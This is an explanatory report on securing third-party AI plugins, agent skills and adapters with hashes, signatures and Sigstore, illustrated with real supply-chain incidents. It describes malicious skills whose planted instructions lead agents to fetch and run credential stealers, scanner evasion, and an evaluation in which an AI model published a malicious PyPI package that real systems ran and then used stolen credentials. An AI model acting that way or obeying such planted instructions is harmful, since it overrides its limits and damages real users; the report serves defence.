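# Binding third-party AI plugins, agent skills and model adapters to verified origins and deployments

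## Third-party AI components and the two kinds of binding

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. Much of what an agent can do comes from parts that neither the model's developer nor the agent's operator wrote. These third-party components take four main forms. A plugin is an installable bundle that extends an agent. A skill is a folder of written instructions, scripts and files that an agent reads and follows for a particular task. A tool server is a program that offers functions for an agent to call. An adapter is a small set of fine-tuned weights added to a base model to change its behaviour. A component's publisher makes and releases it. The host is the system that loads and runs the component, and the deployer operates the host. Many components reach their hosts through a registry,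 a public or private catalogue.

Binding a component means tying it cryptographically to something outside itself. Origin binding protects the host by having it accept a component only if it comes unaltered from an approved publisher. Deployment binding protects the publisher by making its component work only in deployments the publisher has authorised. The two are easy to confuse because they use much the same cryptography.

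The supply of components is already large. In *Packaged, But Not Portable*, Sahu (2026) collected 68,072 plugin bundles from 30,655 public GitHub repositories, along with 157,062 skills that were not part of any plugin. The repositories belonged to 22,901 owners, and few deployers know much about more than a handful of them.

### What a component can do once a host loads it

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs an official catalogue of plugins for its coding agent, Claude Code, including commit-commands, which adds shortcuts for saving and publishing code changes. A Claude Code plugin can contain skills, tool servers and hooks, which are commands that the host runs automatically at set moments, such as after every edit. Anthropic warns that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you", so a hook can read any file, saved password or cloud credential that the user can read. The model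 doesn't decide whether a hook runs, and *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026), by the software company Red Hat, warns that a hook set to fire at the start of each session runs before the user has typed anything. Red Hat also points out that the user consents only once, at installation. A skill may then invoke a command that runs a script that calls a tool server, without the user approving each step.

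In the summer of 2026 a group of companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common package format for skills and tool servers. (GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) gives the date as 6 August and names AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel as partners; Sahu dates publication to 24 July, from the specification's commit history.) According to Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins*, ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code all supported the format at launch. This saves publishers, including dishonest ones, a lot of repackaging. The Agent Plugins specification requires hosts to reject file paths that lead outside the plugin's folder, but it warns that these rules do not sandbox the programs a plugin starts, or confine them to a restricted area. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that the format leaves installation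 and permissions to each agent's developer.

A skill looks more harmless, since most of it is prose. The worked example in Anthropic's *Agent Skills* is pdf-processing, a folder with a main instruction file, a guide to filling in forms, a reference file and a Python script. It loads in stages:

1. At startup the agent receives only the skill's name and description, about 100 tokens of text.
2. When a user's request matches the description, the agent reads the main instruction file into its context, the text from which the model works.
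3. The agent opens the other files only if the task needs them. It runs scripts without reading them, and only their output enters the context.

A skill can act through its prose, which steers the model, and through its scripts, which run as ordinary programs whose code the model may never see. What the prose and scripts can do depends on the host. Through Anthropic's programming interface, pdf-processing would run in a container with no network access and no way to install packages. In Claude Code, the same folder has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. A publisher can also request privileges in the skill itself, using an experimental field in Agent Skills' *Specification* that lists pre-approved tools, though support for the field varies between agents.

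Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside data and functions. GitHub's MCP server, for example, lets an agent work on a user's repositories. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) warns implementers that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". A local server runs as a process that the host starts, and the Model Context Protocol project's security policy notes that it may have the same privileges as the program that launched it. A remote server runs on somebody else's machine and has no direct access to the user's files, but it often has access to an account. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes how users of GitHub's server grant its tools blanket access. The tools may then read and write across public and private repositories, so a malicious or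 compromised tool can copy private material into a public place.

Unlike a plugin or a skill, a model adapter is a set of weights, which the host combines with the base model's own before running the result. Alpaca-LoRA, an early public example from 2023, makes Meta's LLaMA, a model built to continue text, follow instructions instead. Weights alone cannot open a file or a network connection, though some older file formats for them can also carry executable code, which is a good reason to avoid those formats. But an adapter affects every answer the model gives while it is attached, so an adapter inside an agent has indirect access to whatever tools the agent has. Adapters are also very hard to inspect, because a reviewer cannot read a matrix of weights the way they can read a skill from end to end.

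### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same result, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. An attacker who wanted a second file to match a given hash would need on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts by brute force, which is far beyond any conceivable computer. To cover a whole folder such as pdf-processing, the publisher hashes every file and puts the results in a list, the manifest. (Agent developers also use "manifest" for a plugin's description file, which is a different thing and need not contain any hashes.)

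A host that already knows the right hash can detect any alteration, but it needs a trustworthy source for that hash. If the hash comes from a manifest stored beside the files in the registry, an attacker who replaces the files can replace the manifest too.

Digital signatures deal with that. The publisher generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key *sk* secret and gives out the public key *pk*. For a manifest *m* with hash *H(m)*, the publisher computes

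σ = Sign(*sk*, *H(m)*)

and ships the signature σ with the component. The host hashes the manifest it received and computes Verify(*pk*, *H(m)*, σ), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly that manifest. Then it hashes the files and compares them with the list. Anyone can run the check, because it needs only the public key, and nobody can feasibly produce a new valid signature without the private one.

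The host still has to establish whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name, usually for a limited period. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation whose public key the host already trusts. An authority can also certify another authority, so the host may have to follow a chain of certificates back to a key it trusts. The alternative is to accept a publisher's key at first contact and require the same key from then on, which protects every update but not the first installation.

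None of this shows whether the component is any good. Metere (2026) points out in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* that a valid signature on a skill is evidence that some signer endorsed the files at some time, but not evidence of how they behave. Metere compares trusting a skill because of its signature to assuming that a signed program contains no malware.

The common plugin format requires even less. An Agent Plugins description file has ten permitted fields, and none holds a hash or a signature. One field holds the author's name, email and web address, but anyone can type anything there, and the specification forbids hosts from rejecting a plugin merely because the email address is malformed. A host that wants to verify plugins has to add its own checks.

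### Two bindings, two attackers

In origin binding, the deployer distrusts the component. The attacker wants to get bad code, text or weights onto the deployer's machine, for example by uploading a malicious skill to a registry or swapping a file on a download server. Defenders assume that the attacker can tamper with what the host receives but does not have an approved publisher's private key, and that the machine doing the checking has not been compromised. Metere's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who have already compromised the operator's signing key or the software that runs the agent.

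In deployment binding, the publisher instead distrusts the host. The attacker may be the deployer, who wants to run a paid adapter on ten servers with a licence for one, or a thief who has copied the adapter from a legitimate customer. Either attacker has the component and owns the computer on which any check must run, so they can copy the disk, read the memory and edit the program that performs the check.

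Copy protection on games consoles has the same structure. Software for Microsoft's original Xbox carried a signed flag that named the kinds of disc it could start from, normally only factory-made ones. A game copied to a blank disc therefore would not start, and changing the flag broke the signature. But some customers fitted a chip that bypassed the console's checks. They did not need to break the cryptography, because they owned the console that ran the checks and could open it.

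Deployment binding is harder than origin binding because a deployer wants a signature check to work but may want a licence check to fail. A check that the publisher cannot see or protect does little to stop someone with time and full control of the machine. In stronger designs, the publisher ships the component encrypted and releases the key only to an approved deployment, ideally one running in hardware that shields its memory from the machine's operator.

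Neither binding implies the other. Suppose a software firm sells an adapter for reviewing contracts and licenses it to one law firm's server. An employee of the software firm secretly trains the adapter to overlook a certain kind of penalty clause. The licence check passes because this is the right server and the customer has paid, so the law firm runs a malicious component. If the employee's version went through the normal release process, the signature check passes too. Now suppose instead that the adapter has not been tampered with and is correctly signed, but a clerk copies it to a laptop and sells it to a competitor. The signature still verifies because it depends on the bytes and the key, which copying does not change.

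A component's form tends to favour one binding over the other. A skill on the deployer's disk is easy to hash and sign, but almost impossible to lock to one deployment, because the agent must read the text and so the deployer can read it too. The publisher of a remote tool server never hands over the program and can refuse service to any account, which provides deployment binding with almost no extra work. But the host has no files to hash. A signature on the plugin that points to the server covers the server's address, not the program or its output. Red Hat notes that the server's operator can change what it returns without any change to the plugin, and the NSA found that such changes often take effect with no new approval from the user.

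### Three measures of containment

Binding won't keep out every bad component, because publishers lose keys and some publishers are themselves untrustworthy. It therefore makes sense to judge a scheme by how well it contains these failures. Containment has three parts that a deployer or investigator can measure.

Reach is the number of hosts that load the bad component. Red Hat observes that when users install a plugin directly from the current state of its repository, a malicious commit reaches everyone who installs the plugin until somebody removes the commit. Origin binding sharply reduces reach when the attacker is an outsider, but it may not reduce it at all when the attacker has the publisher's key, because every host that trusts the publisher will accept the component. Deployment binding limits reach, at least in principle, because a component authorised for 20 deployments cannot do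 damage in any others unless somebody bypasses the binding.

Privilege covers which files the component can read on each host, which accounts it can use and where it can send data. The pdf-processing skill poses a very different risk on a developer's laptop than on a host with no network access, even though its hash is the same on both.

Duration is how long the component keeps running, from the first load until the last host stops. It combines with reach in a simple way. If *N* hosts load a component and host *i* runs it for time *tᵢ*, the total exposure is

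*E* = *t₁* + *t₂* + … + *t_N*

in host-hours. A bad plugin on 1,000 hosts for two days comes to 48,000 host-hours, and one on 20 hosts for 30 days to 14,400. The figure needs care, though. A script that steals a password finishes in seconds, so removing it after a day instead of a month may save very little. An adapter that slants its answers does more harm the longer people rely on it, and there host-hours are a fair guide.

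Neither kind of binding reduces a component's privileges; sandboxes and permission rules do that. Binding can even increase them if the deployer treats a valid signature as a reason to stop checking the component. Deployers may be tempted to do this because, as Metere warns, operators who must approve every irreversible action soon click yes by habit. Metere would relax those approvals only for behaviour that someone has separately examined or tested. If a deployer relaxes them for any component with a valid signature, an attacker with a stolen key can sign a malicious component and have it run with fewer approvals.

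## How compromised skills and plugins have reached users

Nobody has needed to break a hash function or forge a signature to get a malicious skill onto a user's machine. In the main cases of 2025 and 2026, attackers exploited weak points in how components get their names, publishers, builds and updates. These weak points fall into six types, and one attack can combine several of them:

1. **False name.** The component passes for the work of a product or publisher that has nothing to do with it.
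2. **Hijacked publisher account.** An attacker takes over the account or address from which a genuine publisher releases components.
3. **Dishonest publisher.** The component really does come from the publisher it names, and that publisher means harm.
4. **Corrupted build.** The publisher is honest, but an attacker interferes with the systems that turn its source code into a release.
5. **Later update.** The version that people reviewed and installed is harmless, and a later version is not.
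6. **Content fetched at run time.** The component's files stay the same, but they send the agent to a page or program that somebody can change.

Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a skill with it, so a host that requires only a signature would keep out very few attackers. It is fairer to judge signature checks by whether a host would have refused the component if it accepted only signatures from publishers its deployer had approved.

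### False names and hijacked accounts

The largest early case was on ClawHub, the community marketplace for OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messages. The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones. It traced 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills had professional-looking documentation that listed malware as a "prerequisite" to install first. On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

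Some of these skills relied on false names. Koi found 29 that imitated the name of ClawHub's command-line tool, such as clawhubb and cllawhub, and 17 that were advertised as connecting to Google Workspace. A host that required ClawHub's key for ClawHub's tool would have refused all 29. But this check works only if the host or its user identifies the expected publisher in advance. Someone who mistypes a name and then approves whichever publisher appears will get a fake with a valid signature.

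Estimates of how much of ClawHub was malicious vary widely. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks such attacks, dated a first wave of 28 skills to 27–29 January 2026 and a second of 386 to 31 January–2 February. By 16 February, Koi had raised its count to 824, in a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700 skills. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives a higher total and ties it to 12 accounts. The security firm Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or about 2%, compared with 12% in Koi's first audit. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17% for the platform's first few weeks. Part of the gap exists because the firms counted different things. Snyk's 76 are skills whose written instructions contained an attack that a human reviewer confirmed. None of these counts shows how many people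 ran a malicious skill.

A later operation used false names on a larger scale. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, of which more than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers. These fake skills and servers appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues. Island, which sells security software, also reports over 14 million downloads, but that figure covers the whole operation, not just the AI components.

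Hijacking is possible because some registries don't keep a copy of each skill and only link to the publisher's repository on GitHub. If the publisher renames its account, the old name becomes free. An attacker can register it, recreate the repository and receive everyone who follows the registry's link. CraftedSignal (2026), a threat-intelligence feed, summarises a study that found 121 skills pointing to 7 repositories open to this kind of takeover. The most popular of those skills had over 2,000 downloads. (These figures count skills at risk, not actual takeovers.)

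A signature would stop this attack if the publisher kept its signing key outside the account, because the attacker would gain the address but not the key. If whoever controls the account can also sign, the signature check passes, as it would with a stolen key.

### Dishonest publishers

Many of the ClawHavoc skills had descriptive names, such as solana-wallet-tracker and youtube-summarize-pro, and did not impersonate anyone, so a host had no genuine publisher's key to require. Koi also found two skills outside the main campaign, better-polymarket and polymarket-all-in-one, that appeared to work as search tools for a prediction market. Each had a hidden command in its search function that gave the attacker remote control of the user's machine. If the attackers had signed any of these skills, the signatures would have been genuine.

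A signature alone does not protect users from a dishonest publisher. A list of approved publishers helps only if the deployer has good reason to trust the people on it. VPNCentral reports that ClawHub let any GitHub account more than a week old publish, and that a single account uploaded 677 of the malicious skills. Signatures would have let hosts reject all 677 by blocking one key, although an attacker can generate another.

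In a case that came to light on 30 July 2026, an AI model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. The model found setup instructions for the company's developers that included installing a package from PyPI, and saw that no such package existed. It then opened a PyPI account and published a malicious package under the missing name.

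PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, including a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model took credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then concluded that everything was a simulation.

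The model had planned a false-name attack on a company that did not exist, but the attack on the scanner was simpler because the scanner installed packages from any publisher. A signature from the model's new account would have passed verification. A list of approved publishers would have kept the package off an ordinary host, but a malware scanner can't use such a list because its job is to open packages from unknown publishers, so it has to rely on isolation.

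### Corrupted builds

Origin binding is less effective against a corrupted build, because the bad component comes from a publisher the deployer had good reason to approve. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that runs as an extension to the editor VS Code. In July 2025 an attacker obtained an access token with excessive permissions from the project's build configuration and used it to add code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's automated process then included the change in official release 1.84.0. The added code contained an instruction for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error kept the code from running. A host that checked for Amazon's signature would have accepted the release, because Amazon had issued it.

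The Amazon Q attacker wanted to destroy data, whereas most of the other attackers wanted to steal credentials. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) considers a worse attack, in which a popular component carries a dormant instruction that later makes many agents destroy data at once. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public record of an attack that completed the full sequence.

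The second case affected ordinary software packages, though plugins and tool servers often depend on packages of this kind. On 11 May 2026 malware known as Mini Shai-Hulud got into the releases of TanStack, which makes popular JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026), a project that sets graded standards for secure builds, explains the attack in three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured automatic check ran the proposed code with the main project's privileges.
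2. That code planted altered files in a cache that TanStack's release process also used.
3. When the release process next ran, it loaded the altered files. They took a short-lived login token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish malicious packages.

The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, and the worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI company Mistral. One TanStack package has more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* by the security firm CybelAngel.

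The malicious TanStack versions also carried valid build provenance, the signed record of how, where and from what source a component was built. CybelAngel calls this the first documented case on npm, the main JavaScript registry. The records accurately named TanStack's real repository and release process. If a host had checked the signature, the publisher and the provenance, all three checks would have passed.

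Some reports said that the packages had met SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project disputes this, because Level 3 requires the build platform to isolate builds from each other and from signing credentials. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument is convincing, because the attacker relied on a shared cache and an exposed token, both of which Level 3 forbids. The project also concedes that checking for the expected builder would not have helped. It notes that both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. An alert on packages from failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

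### Later updates and content fetched at run time

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces a July 2026 campaign in which an attacker used a false name and a later update to spread malicious skills on skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel. On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai and copied into it the whole project of paperclipai, the maker of a popular AI tool. The copied skills were harmless when skills.sh first recorded installs on 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys. The leading skill was already eighth on the registry's daily trending list, and six skills in the family had a combined 46,600 recorded installs.

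The skills stayed up until 2 August, when Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs, but that figure doesn't measure the campaign's reach. Zenity stresses that it is not a number of users, because the counter adds up installs across related skills. Separately, Orca Security researchers found that anyone could inflate install counts on one skills marketplace without logging in, according to FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues*.

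The malicious skills were available for about three weeks. The same attacker uploaded the credential stealer to PyPI twice, and defenders spotted it in under two hours the first time and within an hour the second. PyPI is older and has established malware reporting, and the comparison suggests that skill registries are far behind it in detecting malware. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and that users must remove installed copies themselves.

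A host that had approved only the real paperclipai would have rejected the copies from the start. But if a deployer had reviewed the copy on 5 July and approved getpaperclipai, a signature would not have blocked the guide added on 11 July, because the same publisher could sign both versions. Pinning would have blocked it, because a host that pins a component records the hash of the reviewed version and rejects anything else. The host also rejects genuine security fixes until somebody reviews them.

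Pinning a skill's files doesn't protect users when the harmful instructions are outside those files. In June 2026 the security firm AIR demonstrated this with brand-landingpage, a skill for building a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR got the skill accepted into a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, and then advertised it on Instagram. The skill included an instruction for the agent to follow installation steps at a web address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. At first the address led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

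AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The method is much better established than the scale. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the public traces on GitHub and found the skill's file still available in September. Only the address was wrong, and Hoppe observes that an honest author might have written every one of the skill's instructions for a new and changing tool.

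To stop AIR's skill, the deployer would have needed to control which addresses the agent could reach or which programs it could install. A valid signature or a pinned hash would not have stopped it, because the skill itself did not have to change. This weakness is more common than sorting the incidents by type suggests, since the ClawHavoc skills and the skills.sh copies also fetched their malware from outside.

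### What install-time scanners miss

Many marketplaces and deployers rely on scanners, which check skills before installation. Some search for suspicious patterns, some use a language model to judge the text, and some do both. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, passed its skill. Three weeks earlier, the security firm Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by skills.sh. According to The Hacker News, Trail of Bits concluded that attackers have a built-in advantage because they can keep adjusting a skill until it passes.

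The most systematic measurements come from *Cloak and Detonate* (2026), in which researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology surveyed nine skill scanners. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*, the team disguised 1,613 real malicious skills in two ways without changing what the skills did. One disguise got past every scanner more than 90% of the time. The other got past most of the pattern-based scanners more than 80% of the time, and the best of these fell from catching about 99% of the skills to roughly 10%.

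The 99% probably overstates the scanner's performance, because the researchers chose only skills that at least one detector had already flagged. This excluded any that all the detectors miss. The drop is still informative because it was measured on the same skills with the same behaviour.

Stricter scanning can also block skills that aren't malicious. Snyk found security issues in 37% of the ClawHub skills it examined, but confirmed only 2% as malicious. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger audit in which 26% of 42,447 skills had at least one vulnerability. Many of those vulnerabilities are probably honest mistakes that still deserve fixing. But a deployer who blocked every skill with a finding would lose at least a quarter of the available skills, mostly from publishers who meant no harm.

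The Hong Kong team instead runs each skill in a sandbox and watches what it does. In an artificial benchmark, this caught 97% of attacks and raised false alarms on about 2% of harmless skills. It also caught 87% of real malicious skills. The disguises made little difference to detection. Each test takes about two and a half minutes, which is acceptable for a check that runs once at installation. But the sandbox records only what the agent does during the test, so it misses an attack if the agent skips the relevant instruction. It would probably have passed AIR's skill too, because its link still led to Google's real documentation on the day of the review.

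## Signing a component and checking the signer

A publisher ships a signed skill with one extra file containing the manifest and its signature. The host first checks that the signature is valid and belongs to a publisher its deployer has approved. It then hashes the files it received and compares each hash with the manifest.

Suppose the main instructions in Anthropic's example skill, pdf-processing, tell the agent to save each completed form in the user's folder. Someone who controls a download server adds "and send a copy to the archive service" to that line. The host then gets these results (the hashes are invented and cut to eight characters):

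| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash the host computes | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instructions | 7c1e09ab | e2405d3f | No |
| Form-filling guide | 41b6f8d2 | 41b6f8d2 | Yes |
| Reference file | 9a03c57e | 9a03c57e | Yes |
| Python script | d85f126b | d85f126b | Yes |

The host rejects the whole skill if even one line has changed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a similar test on IBM's Granite 3.2 model. After signing the model's folder, the user deletes one configuration file, and the verification program reports "Signature mismatch".

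Writing the new hash into the manifest would not help the attacker, because the publisher's signature would then fail verification. The attacker could instead sign the altered skill with a different key, delete the signature, add a file that the manifest doesn't list, or supply an old version that the publisher did sign. None of these requires breaking any cryptography, and whether they work depends on how strictly the host checks the skill.

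It also matters that one signature covers everything. Red Hat points out that if a publisher signs each file separately, users can mix signed files that were never meant to work together. Signing only some of the files is worse. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that the common practice of signing a model's weights but not its templates and settings did not stop an attack through the templates. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would have stopped the attack, but open model hubs rarely do this.

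### Keyless signing with Sigstore

A publisher with a long-lived private key has to store it safely for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, replaces that key with a login. Signing then works like this:

1. The signer, who may be a person or an automated build process, logs in to an identity provider such as GitHub or Google and receives a short-lived token as proof of identity.
2. The signing program generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
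3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the signer's identity. The certificate expires within minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest with the private key.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and certificate, and the program saves proof of the entry with the signature.
6. The program discards the private key.

People call this "keyless" signing, although a key does exist for a few minutes. The certificate has expired by the time most hosts check the signature, but the log entry is evidence that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

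The log also helps expose misuse. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who releases a model as if the company had signed it. If hosts require a log entry, the insider leaves a public record that the company can find. But a company that never searches the log for its own name will get no warning of an attack, though the records will still be useful afterwards. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners, 13 of them at organisations that use Sigstore, and heard very little about monitoring the logs.

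Eight of the 17 participants praised Sigstore's ease of use. Six had trouble with the log, mostly because it could make private company information public or because they needed to work offline. Six complained about speed or limits on the number of signatures. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and a cloud-software conference, so these numbers don't reliably show how common each problem is.

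With keyless signing, publishers have no long-lived key to lose, but their accounts become more valuable to attackers. Someone who takes over a publisher's GitHub account, or the build process that signs its releases, can get a genuine certificate in the publisher's name. Someone who registers a publisher's abandoned account name might also be able to, if the host compares only names.

### Naming the expected signer

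To check a keyless signature, the host needs to know which signer identity and identity provider to expect. Red Hat's example command specifies an email address and GitHub's login service. The host checks both because a careless provider might let someone log in under another person's email address. When an automated process signs, the identity is usually a particular repository and the build workflow that runs in it.

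A host that accepts any valid signature gets almost no protection. An attacker can open a GitHub account, alter pdf-processing, write a new manifest and sign it through Sigstore. The hashes match, the certificate is genuine and the log contains the entry. Only the name on the certificate is wrong, and the host can detect that only if its deployer has supplied the expected name.

Publishers who use ordinary certificates must get them to the host safely. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* tells users to download the company's certificate from the same GitHub repository that holds its skills. An attacker who took over that repository could replace the skills, their signatures and the certificate together, and a new user's check would pass. Deployers are safer if they save the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and refuse any unexplained replacement.

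A host that checks only who signed a model will accept anything that signer has ever signed. Kliukovkin (2026) warns of this in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, which proposes signature checks for KServe, a widely used system for running models. An attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older version, perhaps one with a known flaw, or a different model from the same publisher. Kliukovkin recommends that the host also check the model's name and, where possible, its version. His design leaves open how a host can tell that a newer version exists.

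A host also needs a rule for missing signatures. Kliukovkin's proposal blocks the model if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes, because an attacker who can replace the model can easily delete the signature beside it. Kliukovkin accepts that the same attacker can then stop the service from starting.

Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) takes a more lenient approach to agent cards, the files that describe an agent and its abilities to other agents. Red Hat's build process signs each card through Sigstore, and its verifier checks that the signature came from the expected repository and workflow. Deployers can start in an audit mode that records failures without blocking anything. Once they switch to enforcement, the verifier blocks cards with bad signatures but still accepts unsigned cards.

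Red Hat chose this so that teams could start signing gradually, which is a sensible way to begin. But the attacker in Red Hat's own example, who swaps a card in storage, can substitute an unsigned one. To prevent that, a deployer would need a list of agents whose cards must be signed. Red Hat also acknowledges that a correctly signed card does not prove that the agent has the skills it claims.

Added files are easier to overlook. If the signed script in pdf-processing uses Python's standard json module, an unsigned file called json.py in the script's folder will run instead, because Python normally looks there first. This happens even though every signed file is intact. For production, NVIDIA's instructions recommend a strict check that fails if the folder contains any unlisted file. But the example commands in NVIDIA's announcement of its signed skills include the option --ignore-unsigned-files,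 which turns that protection off, so anyone who copies them will miss the added json.py.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has turned this procedure into a common format for AI models. It released version 1.0 of its signing program in April 2025, which Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) describe in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. The format itself, OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS, followed in June. An OMS signature is a separate file with three layers:

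- The innermost layer is the manifest, written in a standard form.
- An envelope holds the manifest and its signature together.
- An outer bundle adds what the host needs to check the signature. For keyless signing, this is the certificate and the log entry.

Instead of using Sigstore's login system, publishers can sign with a certificate from a company's own authority, a self-issued certificate, or a bare key pair, according to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). These options suit networks with no internet connection. But the publisher must again protect a long-lived key, and the deployer needs a trustworthy way to get the matching certificate or public key. Red Hat adds that many organisations discourage self-issued certificates.

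Hashing a large model can delay its delivery, depending on when the host does it. In Kliukovkin's tests, hashing a 140 GB model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas reading the whole model again afterwards to hash it added 53%. Adapters are much smaller, so the difference hardly matters for them.

OMS works on a folder of files in any model format, so a publisher can sign an adapter the same way as a full model. The base model's signature doesn't cover the adapter. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an AI security industry coalition, calls for a new signature whenever someone fine-tunes, converts or otherwise changes a model.

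In practice, the publisher's signature often doesn't carry over to the file people run. Many people run quantised models, whose weights have been compressed to fit on ordinary computers, usually by someone other than the original publisher. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such models on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, and found that none recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

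The person who converts a model can sign the result, but Liu and Tsai note that a dishonest converter's signature on a file with a hidden backdoor would be just as valid. They also reproduced seven of eight compressed files from four of the repositories exactly after supplying two settings missing from the descriptions, so better records could solve much of the problem, at least for recent models. Similarly, if someone merges an adapter into its base model and compresses the result, neither publisher's signature covers the file that users run.

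### How many components carry signatures

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. It has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* claims that this made it the first major model hub to offer signatures. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge, but the badge doesn't show whether the copy on a user's disk is authentic. NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, doesn't check the signature automatically. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, NIM compares checksums, and users who want to verify the signature must download it and the certificate and run the check themselves. Probably few users do this. Google has also worked on signing its models with Sigstore, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

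For public hubs, the best measurements are from 2023. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, counted signatures on packages with at least five versions:

| Registry | What publishers sign | Share signed in 2023 | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java software) | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (software containers) | Container versions | 1.0% | 100% |
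| PyPI (Python software) | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | Saved changes to a model's repository | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, 296 of 2.02 million changes had a valid signature, or about one in 6,800. The researchers could not find out why the other signatures failed, because Hugging Face declined to share its users' public keys. On Maven Central and PyPI, nearly all failures involved missing, expired or otherwise unusable public keys. A signature on one change is weaker than an OMS signature because it doesn't cover the whole model.

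Maven Central was the only one of the four registries to require signatures. PyPI withdrew support for them in May 2023. Docker Hub's signing tool prevents users from uploading bad signatures, which explains why 100% of its signatures were valid. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no evidence that publishers responded to news of major attacks or to new government guidance. If hubs want publishers to sign, they will probably have to require it and provide good tools.

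These figures predate OMS, and there seems to be no comparable count since then for models, adapters or skills. For skills, the main example is again NVIDIA, which publishes a signature file with each of its verified skills. The signature covers everything in the folder, including the instructions and scripts, but NVIDIA describes the work as a public experiment.

The large skill marketplaces rely on other checks. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that ClawHub used malware scanners and a language model's judgement, while SkillHub rated skills on six qualities, including security and usefulness. A third marketplace, SkillsMP, published no evaluation data. The study lists no publisher signatures among these checks. (It does mention "signature-based scanning" at ClawHub, but this means comparing files with known malware.)

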